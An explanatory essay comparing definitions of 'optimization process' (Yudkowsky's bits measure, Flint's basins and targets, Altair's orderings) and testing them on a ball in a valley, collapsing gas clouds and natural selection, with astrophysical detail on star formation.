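# Which natural processes count as optimization processes: stars, gravitational collapse and natural selection compared

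## What "optimization process" means, and the dispute over stars

An optimization process is, roughly, a process that reliably brings about outcomes that would be improbable without it and that rank high on some ordering of possible outcomes, such as wins over draws over losses, or fitter organisms over less fit ones. A strong chess player is an example, because the player keeps winning games that random moves would almost never win. Natural selection is another, although it has no mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, developed this meaning of the phrase in a series of blog posts in 2008. People who use it still disagree about the exact definition, and much of the disagreement is about natural processes, which have no player whose aims one could ask about.

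Stars became a disputed case almost at once. In his post "Aiming at the Target", published on 26 October 2008, Yudkowsky named human intelligence and, over geological time, cumulative natural selection as two powerful optimization processes. In the closing paragraph, he wrote that people once saw battles between constellations and that stars burn longer and brighter than anything biology or human craft has made, but that "stars are neither optimization processes, nor products of strong optimization pressures". He added that they are not gods and that "there is no true power in them". He gave no argument for this and seems to have expected everyone to agree, but several of his readers didn't.

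Yudkowsky wanted the term because he was trying to say how anyone could recognise intelligence without assuming a humanlike mind. The preceding post in the series, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), imagines a weak chess player watching the champion Garry Kasparov face a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can't tell the two levels of skill apart, and would guess the same next move for either of them. Yudkowsky argues that to believe Kasparov is better is to predict that the final position will be one in which Kasparov has won, which doesn't require foreseeing the moves. In the same way, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport may be unable to guess a single turn in a strange city and still be quite sure of the destination. Biologists who study natural selection are in a similar position, since they can't predict the exact form of the next organism. He therefore found "intelligence"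 too narrow a word and chose "optimization process".

A later post, *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), sets the puzzle on another planet, where an explorer finds a machine with meshed gears and superconducting cables and has no idea what it is for. Yudkowsky thinks the explorer can still recognise it as designed, because its parts solve problems that would come up under almost any stable goal. Hard metal keeps its shape, for example, and gears carry force from one place to another. Without any criterion for judging the object, the explorer would have no reason to single out the machine rather than a cloud or a rainstorm. Yudkowsky's practical concern was AI, and in *Optimization* (2008) he argued that a machine with enough power to steer the future could kill people whether or not anyone agreed to call it intelligent.

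### Optimizers and their products

The sentence about stars contains two independent claims, that a star doesn't optimize anything and that nothing optimized the star. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky insists on distinguishing the processes that optimize, which are natural selection and, much more recently, human thought, from their products, such as cats and butterflies. He describes the history of life on Earth as "optimization power in, and optimized products out".

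Something can be a product of optimization, an optimizer, both or neither. A car is a product of optimization but not much of an optimizer. Yudkowsky's standard example is the Toyota Corolla. If you shuffled its atoms at random, you would almost never get a wheeled cart, let alone a working car, so its designers hit a very small target. The design still isn't optimal, because some arrangements of the same atoms would make a faster and safer car. Natural selection is an optimizer that nothing had optimized when it began. Yudkowsky calls it accidental, a process that "just started happening one day" in a tidal pool. A human being is both a product of evolution and a designer of cars, while a star, on Yudkowsky's account, is neither an optimizer nor a product of optimization.

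His commenters disputed both parts of his claim. One agreed that stars do not optimize but argued that they are products of strong selection, because innumerable dust clouds never became stars. Another, Tim Tyler, argued that stars do optimize, since they maximise entropy production. Tyler's opponents replied that the term must exclude stars, because a definition that covered anything that raises entropy would cover everything.

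In the exchange that followed, a critic told Tyler that stars don't plan, and that gravity doesn't plot a course for a ball down a hill. Someone else in the thread pointed out that evolution doesn't plan either, and Yudkowsky counts evolution as an optimization process, so the absence of a plan can't be what disqualifies a star. Tyler denied that his usage covered everything and offered a salt crystal as something that doesn't optimize, at least on ordinary timescales. But his usage was broad enough to include gas expanding to fill a box.

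In a 2012 discussion of the same post, *Seq Rerun: Aiming at the Target*, one reader still hadn't found a non-circular definition of "optimization process" that clearly includes human minds, the chess computer Deep Blue and evolution, and clearly excludes a rock on the ground and water running downhill.

### Counting bits

The day after the remark about stars, Yudkowsky published *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which gives a way to express optimization power as a number. It doesn't mention stars, so readers have to calculate a star's score themselves.

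The calculation needs three ingredients. The first is a space of outcomes, meaning everything that could have happened. Next comes an ordering of those outcomes from worse to better, in which ties are fine. The last is a baseline: a probability distribution over the outcomes that describes what to expect if no optimization is going on. Now take the outcome that did happen, and add up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high. Call the total p. Then

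bits of optimization = log₂(1/p)

Each extra bit halves the share of the baseline that does at least as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposals of this kind, gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. One chance in a million is about 20 bits, the most that a reply in the 2008 thread allowed for the selection of one star-forming cloud out of a million. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the improbabilities quickly become unmanageable. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reshufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

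The words "at least as high" matter because any particular result of a complicated process is improbable, including every worthless one. Improbability alone is therefore not evidence of optimization. The relevant measure is how rarely the baseline produces a result this good or better.

Suppose ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences, and if more heads is better, this one is the best of them, so it scores 10 bits. Nine heads would score only about 6.5 bits, because eleven sequences have at least nine heads. In the table below, the result is always ten heads, and only the ordering or the baseline changes.

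| Ordering | Baseline | Chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More heads is better | Fair coin | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Heads on the first toss is better; the rest don't matter | Fair coin | 1/2 | 1 |
| More tails is better | Fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| More heads is better | Coin that lands heads 90% of the time | about 0.35 | about 1.5 |
| More heads is better | Two-headed coin | 1 | 0 |

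Ten heads can therefore count as anywhere from 0 to 10 bits of optimization, and examining the coins more closely can't settle the number. A claim that a process optimizes strongly is incomplete without an ordering and a baseline. Neither side in the 2008 thread supplied both.

Even a complete score doesn't show what produced the result. A commenter on the measure pointed out that a 10-bit outcome, though luck does that well only once in 1,024 tries, is evidence against an optimizer if every optimizer one might expect to find would reach at least 100 bits. To credit a process with an outcome, you also need to know what outcomes that process tends to produce.

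### Choosing the ordering afterwards

Suppose instead that the ten tosses come out as a jumble of heads and tails. If we rank that exact sequence first and every other sequence equal last, it also scores 10 bits. Alex Altair, a researcher who has tried to make Yudkowsky's idea mathematically precise, describes this as a paradox in *Draft: Detecting Optimization* (2023), because if any ordering is allowed, every system seems to optimize strongly for whatever state it ends in. The 2012 readers had made the same complaint about gravity, since any process looks like a superb optimizer if its target is chosen after seeing where things end up.

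Yudkowsky anticipated this problem. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he argues that positing a target is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Specifying the jumbled sequence as the target takes ten binary digits, because it is one of 1,024 possible sequences. Predicting the tosses from that target saves only ten digits, so the overall description is no shorter. "More heads is better" takes a few words to state, and it also makes a prediction about the next ten tosses.

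This excludes contrived orderings but not gravity, because "lower is better" is about as short as an ordering can be, and it keeps on predicting. To exclude cases like gravity, Yudkowsky relies on a further condition, that there is no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Optimization is the better description when you can foresee a narrow final outcome but not the steps, as with Kasparov. For water running downhill, the law of gravity describes both the steps and the outcome, and, as one of the 2012 readers noted, it also describes the motions of the planets.

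That condition would probably exclude stars. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it concerns the observer's knowledge more than the thing observed. A powerful enough mind could predict a person the way an engineer predicts a machine, without needing the idea that the person is optimizing. So if stars fail the test because physicists understand them well, Kasparov would also fail it when judged by a being that understood him well.

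### What would have happened otherwise

The baseline is more problematic than the ordering. In *Draft: Introduction to Optimization* (2023), Altair treats it as a choice that depends on what you want to measure. For a rocket carrying samples back to Earth from a distant planet, the baseline could be the chance of ending up anywhere in the volume of space containing both planets, or it could include only flights with the same starting place and energy. The second baseline assumes more knowledge, and the same safe landing counts as fewer bits of optimization against it.

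A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that a sensible measure should reflect the difference. Using a different baseline for each place would do this, but the commenter argued that finding the right baseline is then the entire problem, since the baseline already contains the judgement about what is hard. Another participant complained that no outcome would surprise an observer who knew everything, so nothing would count as an optimizer. A defender of the measure replied that the surprise is conditional. You ask how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer, and you can ask that even when you know there is one.

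The reply works for chess, where the baseline is a game with Kasparov replaced by someone making random legal moves. For a star, it's much less clear what to remove. If the baseline includes gravity, a large enough cold cloud was always going to collapse, so the score is close to zero. If the baseline leaves gravity out, a dense ball of gas is extremely improbable and the score is enormous. The two sides disagree about whether gravity is part of the background or part of the optimizing, so they can't use the formula to settle it.

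If all states are equally likely beforehand, a process that ends in a class containing 99.9999% of them scores almost nothing, as a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* said of rising entropy. Tyler's example of gas filling a box is such a process. To give it a substantial score, he would have to use a baseline in which the gas tends to stay put.

### An ordering without a mind

Yudkowsky speaks of "implicit preferences" and says that natural selection prefers more efficient replicators. "Prefers" in this sense doesn't require a mind. Some inherited variants leave more copies of themselves than others, and over the generations they make up more and more of the population. An observer can rank the variants by how well they reproduce in their environment and predict which way the population will move. The ranking is real in the sense that the prediction can fail. In a comment under *Optimization*,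 Yudkowsky explained that he said "optimization process" instead of "optimizer" partly to include natural selection.

Altair drops the word "preference" because it suggests an agent that has the ranking in mind, which he regards as a special case. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a later, similar piece, adds that a system can optimize without containing an optimizer, and that there may then be "no one" to call one state better than another.

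Yudkowsky says that all this is an approximation. Neither evolution nor human beings have consistent goals, and calling them optimization processes describes the kind of work they do without claiming that they do it perfectly. But suppose gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. He concludes that a population going through that cycle isn't optimizing, because there is no consistent ranking of the variants for it to move up.

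If "fitter" only means "whatever survived", then somebody picked the ordering afterwards, and evolution succeeds by definition, just as gravity did. An ordering like "grows faster on this particular food" avoids this problem, because an experimenter can measure growth before the competition begins.

Natural selection has an ordering without having a mind, so lacking a mind doesn't rule out an ordering for a star. Later writers in this tradition have mostly accepted that. When a reader suggested that a solar flare would qualify under his criteria, Altair agreed that it probably would, and said he meant optimization to be a weak notion that includes balls rolling into basins. *Defining optimization* also openly accepts this implication, counting such systems as optimizers and treating agents as the more interesting class. This greatly weakens the complaint that a wide definition is useless,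 because a property that nearly everything has can still be informative to measure, as weight is. But if a wide definition includes both a star and a lineage of bacteria, it still has to explain how they differ. Four questions capture most of the difference.

1. What is the ordering, and could someone have written it down before seeing the result?

2. What is the baseline? In a natural process this mostly means deciding which forces to treat as background.

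3. Does the system recover from disturbance? Yudkowsky's measure looks only at how improbable the end state is, whereas Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) turns on whether a system still reaches its target after something has knocked it off course.

4. Do gains carry over to the next round? A cat's brain learns throughout the cat's life, and Yudkowsky points out that the learning is lost when the cat dies, so the next cat starts again. The improvements that natural selection makes to cats pass to the kittens, and later improvements build on them.

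## A ball rolling into a valley

If you let go of a ball on the side of a valley, it rolls down, swings back and forth across the bottom and comes to rest. Flint works through this case in *The ground of optimization* and counts it as optimization, though few people would call it that in ordinary speech. It makes a good test for a definition because the system is so simple, with nothing in it that searches, learns or copies itself. If a definition excludes the ball, it's easy to see which condition is responsible. A definition that includes it will have trouble excluding a collapsing gas cloud.

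### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that can start anywhere in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, and tends to end up in a smaller set, the target. It must keep tending towards the same target even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint applies this definition to whole physical systems. Here the system is the ball and the valley together, so we don't have to decide which of them is optimizing.

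A ball rolling into a valley counts as an optimization process. Its basin is every position in the valley, and its target is the lowest point, or the set of low points if the floor has several dips. The ball still reaches the target if something pushes it sideways halfway down or speeds it up. But the basin has limits. A ball on the far side of the ridge rolls somewhere else, and a ball carved into a cube doesn't roll at all.

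One reviewer of the essay called the condition about disturbances redundant, since a shove that leaves the ball inside the basin only gives it a new starting point there. That seems right, as long as a "configuration" includes everything about the system, such as speed and shape as well as position. Without that condition, the definition describes what mathematicians call an attractor, a set of states that the surrounding states move into. Flint says that his idea and an attractor are very close.

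Flint also grades optimizing systems on three scales. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. The ball does poorly because it tolerates little besides changes in position and speed. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, but a tree doesn't, because no one part of it grows the rest. Flint doesn't rate the ball for duality. Calling the slope the engine would explain very little, because the slope is the same whether or not a ball is on it. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it working just as well. The ball fails this test because you would have to dig a new valley to make it stop somewhere else.

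Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. The robot makes the system more robust but also fragile in a new way, because one flipped bit in its memory might disable it, and a flipped sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint places both systems on one continuous scale, with the ball alone at the weak end.

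His examples of systems that fail are billiard balls and a satellite. If you move one billiard ball while the others are still bouncing, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so there is no arrangement that the table returns to. If you nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit.

The billiard example is weak. A reader suggested taking "every ball is stationary" as the target, which the table reaches however much you move the balls about, and Flint agreed that the table then qualifies, just as a ball on a hill does. He had excluded it only by choosing the exact final arrangement as the target. The satellite is a better example of a system that doesn't qualify, although Flint later confuses the point by offering an orbit as a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into. An ideal orbit isn't a limit cycle, because it doesn't draw in nearby paths. A satellite low enough to be slowed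 by the atmosphere does eventually come down, though.

### Counting the ball's bits

On Yudkowsky's measure, the ball's score depends on how precisely its position is measured. Suppose the valley is a line 1 km long, the baseline makes the ball equally likely to be anywhere along it, and positions nearer the lowest point rank higher. If you know only that the ball has stopped within the one-metre stretch at the bottom, then p is 1/1,000 and the score is log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. If a finer measurement shows that the same ball, in the same place, is within the central millimetre, the score is about 20 bits. With an instrument accurate to a nanometre, it could reach about 40.

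The additional bits come from the precision of the description, not from anything extra the ball did. In a footnote to *Draft: Detecting Optimization*, Altair points out that any single exact state in a continuous system has probability zero, so a target consisting of one such state gives an infinite score.

Flint's comparison of basin and target has a similar weakness. One reader pointed out that you can add any number of dummy variables to the description of a system and specify that they all reset to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as you like while the target stays the same size, so a weak system can look like a strong optimizer.

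The score also depends on how much the baseline includes. In Altair's *Draft: Introduction to Optimization*, someone drops many simple probes onto a foggy planet and finds that they roll far from their landing spots and gather in clusters. This is surprising if you expected the probes to stay roughly where they landed. Once you learn that the planet is covered in huge craters, the clusters are what you should expect. The ball's 10 bits are likewise measured against a baseline that leaves out the slope of the ground.

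### When mechanics is the better description

Under Yudkowsky's better-description rule, a system counts as optimizing only when we can foresee a narrow outcome but not the steps leading to it. In a smooth valley, we can predict both using basic mechanics, so the ball's bits would not count as optimization.

But suppose boulders cover the slope. The ball now bounces off them, and a tiny change in where you release it changes its whole route. We can no longer predict the steps, but we can still predict that the ball will end up at the bottom, as long as it doesn't get stuck. If we take Yudkowsky's wording literally, adding the boulders has turned the ball into an optimizer.

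The ball can probably still be excluded as an optimization process because the outcome has a mechanical explanation. Friction drains the ball's energy until it can fall no further, and you can know this without knowing the route. But this explanation names a quantity that decreases as the ball rolls, which isn't very different from naming an ordering. Two observers who know different amounts of physics could also reach different verdicts on the same ball.

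The ball's determinism is not what disqualifies it as an optimization process. In the discussion under his 2008 post on measuring optimization power, Yudkowsky said that a program that plays provably perfect checkers is an optimization process, and as powerful as one can be in that game. He called the program's determinism irrelevant.

Another commenter in that discussion asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent. Physicists can use the principle to work out how a planet moves without mentioning forces. They consider every path it could take between two places in a given time, and for each path they add up the kinetic energy minus the potential energy from moment to moment. The total is the action, and the planet's real path is usually the one with the smallest action. The commenter couldn't predict how several bodies would move under one another's gravity, but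 afterwards always found that their real paths had less action than any the commenter could have come up with. A weak chess player has the same experience with Kasparov's moves, which the player can't predict but later finds to be better than their own ideas.

By Yudkowsky's criterion, the motion of planets along paths of least action isn't an optimization process, because Newton's laws predict the same paths one moment at a time, and describing the motion as minimizing adds no further predictions. Flint's definition excludes it because the action ranks whole paths and doesn't give the planets a state to settle into. A planet that an asteroid knocks off course follows a new least-action path and has no tendency to return to the old one. A ball without friction would obey the principle exactly and roll back and forth across the valley forever.

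The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different difficulty, that the score may not reflect how much effort a task takes. Suppose the task is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs succeed, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. If the digits instead have to form an MP3 file of a pleasant song, vastly more outputs succeed, so the score is lower, but the task seems much harder.

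Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the solution at once, as our minds invent the short program without noticeable effort. Someone who could only try random strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find it the harder of the two. He concluded that bits measure something more basic than what impresses people. This is a fair defence of the measure, but if we accept it, we can't treat a high score as a sign of sophistication, and the ball can have a high score too. He added that with only one problem to go on, the message "this is the goal" may be no shorter than "this is the output".

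### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, a researcher who wanted a definition that could be applied to a system's inner workings, argued against a simpler one, which says that a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity would be much lower with the system absent or scrambled. His counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, so by the simpler definition it is optimizing for water in the bottle.

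Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's criterion handles the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a better description of it. So he gave his liver as another example, since it is much harder to describe. If his liver stopped working, he would earn no money, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because its target is no smaller than its basin. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. A displaced ball does roll back, and on this definition that is the only difference between the two. In the liver example, Flint thinks that a person earning money and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there may be no answer to which organ is doing the optimizing. He compares that question to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

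Requiring the target to be smaller than the basin has a drawback. One reader imagined a highly capable machine whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which abandons that goal once anything disturbs the pieces. Its basin and its target are the same, so Flint's definition would exclude it along with the cap.

Filan later found failures in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he constructs optimizers that make no difference to the outcome, borrowing from thought experiments about moral responsibility in which a person freely does something that would have happened anyway. Flint's robot, which stands by to deal with any barrier, can illustrate this. On a clear slope, the ball would reach the bottom even without the robot, so a test based only on what would happen without it would not count the robot as an optimizer.

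### Any path is optimal for something

Any sequence of coin tosses gets a perfect score if someone ranks that exact sequence first, and the same is true of any physical path. If a ball rolling into a valley gets stuck against a boulder 137 metres from the bottom, someone can claim afterwards that this spot was its target.

Altair answers by asking what else might explain the result. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million tries, while a coin rigged to land heads does it every time. Even if you had given a rigged coin only one chance in ten thousand beforehand, it would now be about a hundred times more likely than a fair one. Supposing that a coin was rigged to produce a particular jumble of heads and tails gains nothing, because there are about a million possible jumbles and you had no reason to suspect that one in advance. For the same reason, saying that the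 ball was heading for that boulder doesn't help explain what it did.

This rules out the boulder, but the ball still counts as an optimizer, because "it was heading for low ground" is a simple target that we can keep using to predict its motion. Simple orderings of this kind are also very easy to find. For the ball, one is mechanical energy, which combines height and speed and only ever falls. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. Height alone doesn't work, because it keeps rising again. If the ball starts 50 metres up and loses a fifth of its energy on each crossing, it climbs to 40 metres on the far side, then 32 metres on the near side. Any system that follows fixed laws and reliably settles somewhere has at least one ordering like this, because you can rank its states by the time left until it settles, which falls by one second every second.

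*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the example of two gases that start in separate halves of a container. If you rank the states by entropy, the gases move up the ranking as they mix, although no part of the container is responsible. Moving along an ordering is therefore a very easy condition to meet. Whether maximum entropy is a proper target becomes important with black holes.

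*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for agency. It points out that you can give a rock the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it's a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so. The paper draws on a known result about inferring goals from behaviour, which is that if every outcome is worth zero, anything a system does is optimal. It concludes that we need a further principle to say which goals are meaningful, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

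That conclusion may be too strong. Altair's preference for simple targets is such a principle, and it isn't arbitrary in the way preferring rocks to thermostats would be, since it also improves predictions. But it doesn't deal with goals that a system can't affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse that can't reach any cheese. Nothing the mouse does would bring it closer to success, so wandering at random fits the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behavior. By the same reasoning, the ball would count as a perfect optimizer of the weather on Jupiter, because nothing it does could affect that weather.

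### Accepting the ball

Some researchers count the ball as an optimizer. Altair wrote a wiki for Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, and says in *About this wiki* that its statements about optimization are the group's opinions. *Defining optimization*, the page that counts attractors as optimizers, calls them "boring optimization" because most people care about optimization that is unusual or impressive, and a ball in a valley is neither. *Order-theoretic optimization* says that a ball rolling down a hill is optimizing, but expresses discomfort with that conclusion.

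Counting the ball as an optimizing system leaves open how strongly it optimizes. An ordering ranks states without measuring how much better one is than another, so it often can't determine which of two systems optimizes more strongly. The wiki's page on *Optimization* proposes measuring optimization in bits, and bits per unit of time, for systems with a baseline. It reserves robustness and retargetability for systems whose optimization can be traced to a particular region, such as a robot. Flint applies robustness to any optimizing system and would rate the ball's robustness as low, whereas Dovetail doesn't rate it.

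*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, one that a system can hold only while energy flows through it, as with a flame. A ball at rest in a valley needs no such flow, so its resting place doesn't count as a goal. Heylighen adds this restriction because a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl doesn't match our intuitive idea of pursuing a goal.

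Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that this restriction would also exclude systems with much richer behaviour. They studied Lenia, a computer simulation in which certain patterns hold their shape as they travel across a grid. They blanked out regions of the grid so that a pattern could get no information from them. They then sent four kinds of pattern towards these regions on 360 headings. Three of the four tended to turn away, although nobody had designed them to, and the fourth usually died.

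Cool and colleagues explain this with the same concepts that apply to the ball. Each pattern is an attractor, and after a disturbance it either recovers its shape or leaves the basin and breaks up. A pattern can change heading and still be the same pattern, and the largest turns came during long, distorted recoveries that seemed to pass close to the edge of the basin. Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, so these patterns don't meet Heylighen's condition. Cool and colleagues would rather put everything, including the ball in a bowl, on one spectrum according to how complex the attractors and their basins are. They don't yet have a formula for this.

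A ball in a long, level gutter shows what such a formula would have to capture. If you knock it up the side at an angle, it returns to the bottom of the gutter but comes to rest further along. Like the Lenia patterns, it recovers one property while another can change. The difference is that the ball's new position along the gutter depends only on how you hit it, and is as likely to be nearer to a hole as further away.

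## A gas cloud collapsing into a star

Unlike a ball, which can only roll into a valley that already exists, a gas cloud collapsing into a star supplies its own gravity, and the pull gets stronger as the gas packs together. One of the commenters in 2008 had this process in mind when arguing that stars are products of strong selection. Whether the argument works depends on how clouds collapse and how often they fail to collapse.

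### From cold gas to a star

Stars form in molecular clouds, which are mainly hydrogen molecules at about 10 to 50 K (degrees above absolute zero). Turbulence squeezes some of the gas into denser lumps called cores. A core's gravity pulls its gas inward, while the gas's pressure pushes outward. In 1902 the physicist James Jeans worked out when gravity is stronger than pressure.

Imagine a uniform ball of gas with mass M and radius R. Its gravitational energy is 3GM²/5R and its heat energy is 3kT/2 for each particle, where G is the gravitational constant, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The ball collapses if its gravitational energy is more than twice its heat energy. At a given temperature and density, this happens only above a certain mass, which astronomers call the Jeans mass:

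Jeans mass = (5kT/Gm)^(3/2) × (3/4πρ)^(1/2)

Here m is the average mass of a gas particle and ρ is the density. *Star Formation*, a review chapter (Kuruwita, Tychoniec and Federrath, 2024), gives the density of a typical core as about 100,000 hydrogen molecules per cubic centimetre. At that density and 10 K, the formula gives a Jeans mass of about 1.7 times the mass of the Sun. The mass needed for collapse rises with temperature and falls with density, so it would be eight times higher at 40 K and ten times lower at a hundred times the density.

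Published values of the Jeans mass vary because astronomers use different numerical factors in the formula. For gas ten times thinner, Offner, Taylor and Grudić (2025), in *The Life and Times of Star-Forming Cores*, give about 1 solar mass, while the version above gives about 5. The formula also assumes uniform gas without magnetic fields, so *ALMAGAL VI* (2025), which compares it with the spacing of real cores, treats it as a simplified model. The formula still works fairly well in simulations. In *The Role of Magnetic Fields in the Formation of High-Mass Star-Forming Cores* (2025), simulated cores first became gravitationally bound, or able to hold together by their own gravity, at close to the Jeans mass of their cloud, typically 2.6 solar masses. The strength or absence of a magnetic field made little difference.

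Gas that falls inward gains energy. If it kept that energy as heat, the rising pressure would soon stop the collapse. But thin gas is transparent to infrared light, so the heat escapes as radiation, and the temperature hardly changes until the density reaches about 10 billion particles per cubic centimetre. This cooling also lets a core break into pieces. As the density rises at a steady temperature, the Jeans mass falls, and parts of the core can become heavy enough to collapse separately. By the time the gas begins to trap heat, the Jeans mass has dropped from 1.7 solar masses to about 0.005, or five or six times the mass of Jupiter. The heating then stops further fragmentation.

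Pressure now supports the centre for a while as a ball whose radius is about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The ball gets hotter as more gas falls onto it. At about 2,000 K its hydrogen molecules break apart, which uses up heat that would otherwise have raised the pressure, and the centre collapses a second time. This produces a protostar a few times wider than the Sun. The protostar keeps contracting and becomes a star when its centre is hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse.

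A slowly turning core spins faster as it shrinks, and this can stop the collapse. Kuruwita and colleagues note that a core of one solar mass would stop shrinking at 2.7 million times the Sun's radius if it kept all its angular momentum. To become a star, it has to lose more than 99.9% of it. Magnetic fields carry this angular momentum away, largely by launching jets and winds from the disc around the young star.

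The most common masses for newborn stars are between 0.1 and 0.5 times the Sun's. Stars above one solar mass are steeply rarer with increasing mass, although a few exceed 100 solar masses. The kind of turbulence in the cloud may affect these figures. In simulations that Kuruwita and colleagues describe, the median star had 0.4 solar masses in clouds stirred by squeezing motions and 0.6 in clouds stirred by swirling motions, but the uncertainties overlap.

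### How little of the gas becomes stars

Most of the gas in a molecular cloud never becomes part of a star. *Cloud Scale Star Formation and Gas Scaling Relations in the Milky Way* (Sarkar, Baug et al., 2026) cites typical shares of 1–6% for whole clouds and 8–20% for the denser clumps inside them. In the paper's own sample of 45 clouds, the share reached 33%, and heavier clouds tended to convert a smaller share of their gas. *Gravitational Binding and Star Formation in Molecular Clouds of the Milky Way* (Myers, Heyer et al., 2025) estimates about 2% for Orion A, a well-studied nearby cloud. The theoretical models in *The Star Formation Factory revisited I* (2026) give similar averages of 1.6–6% for clouds of up to about 600,000 solar masses.

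Clouds also form stars slowly. *Which Molecular Cloud Structures Are Bound?* (2021) traces this puzzle to 1974, when astronomers calculated that stars would form at about 100 times the observed rate if every cloud in the Milky Way were falling freely inward. Jiao, Wu and colleagues cite estimates of 150 to 180 times in *Gravitationally Bound Gas Determines Star Formation in the Galaxy* (2025). The difference seems to be largely because much of the gas isn't gravitationally bound. Jiao and colleagues separated bound from unbound gas in 37 clouds and found that the star formation rate rises in proportion to the mass of the bound gas.

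Young stars also interrupt the process. *From short-lived to long-lived clouds* (2026) describes simulations of a galaxy resembling NGC 300, a nearby spiral. In one run, the stars had no effect on their surroundings, and nearly all the gas in a cloud became stars within one free-fall time, the time that gas without pressure would take to fall to the centre. In a comparable run that included the effects of massive stars, about 7% did. Bazzi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The lifetime of 100,000 molecular clouds in the nearby Universe*, studied real clouds in 66 galaxies and found that a cloud lasts only about 1% of the time it would need to turn all its gas into stars.

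### One cloud in a million

Yudkowsky replied to the commenter's point about the clouds that never became stars by saying that picking one cloud out of a million gives 20 bits at most, and that those bits would accomplish little because clouds differ so little. He didn't expect stars to contain complex machinery comparable to that in the smallest bacterium. If evolution hasn't started anywhere else in the galaxy, he would expect the rest of the Milky Way to contain less interesting complexity than one butterfly.

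One in a million is far too generous to the commenter. *The Molecular Clouds of M31* (2024) cites surveys in which 22% or 60% of the Milky Way's clouds are gravitationally bound, depending on which form of carbon monoxide astronomers used to map them. Picking out the bound clouds therefore amounts to about 2 bits or less. Myers and colleagues also found that many clouds form stars without being bound as a whole. In such clouds, small cores can collapse while the rest of the gas stays where it is.

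The odds are lower for a single core. In the simulations by Offner and colleagues, only about 8% of cores contained a protostar, which equals 3.6 bits. If we count gas instead of cores, a share of 1–6% gives between 4 and 7 bits. We could also include the earlier stage in which the clouds form. Bazzi and colleagues use an estimate that only about 3% of the shock waves passing through thin gas form a cloud, which adds 5 bits. Even with the most selective estimates, the total is only about 12 bits.

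Longer odds wouldn't help the commenter much, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the odds. If only one cloud in 10^24 had ever become a star, the selection would still amount to just about 80 bits. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with an unusually small genome, has about 580,000 base pairs, which can hold up to 1.16 million bits. Natural selection didn't fix all of those bits, but the gap is still very large.

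Turbulence gives each cloud a different pattern of filaments and eddies, and the cores that Offner and colleagues followed had very different histories. The other half of Yudkowsky's reply, that clouds differ too little, is therefore false if we take it literally. But the rate at which a cloud forms stars seems to depend on only a few bulk properties. In the theory that Kuruwita and colleagues present, the four properties are the balance between motion and gravity, the speed of the turbulence, how much the turbulence compresses the gas rather than swirling it, and the strength of the magnetic field. Twenty bits, five for each property, could fix all four to one part in 32 and leave everything else about the cloud to chance.

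Luck also affects which cores collapse. Offner and colleagues found that cores that form stars evolve at first much like many cores that later disperse, so some of the selection doesn't favour any particular trait. Selection can also act only on the clouds that exist, and none of the million contains even a crude machine for it to favour. A cloud that becomes a star leaves no modified copies for another round of selection. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds, although the number of clouds and the differences between them matter less than he suggested.

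### With gravity and without it

The commenter also suggested that the physical rules behind star formation might themselves count as a powerful form of selection. If so, we should compare the star with the same gas before it collapsed, instead of comparing one cloud with other clouds. The two comparisons give very different numbers.

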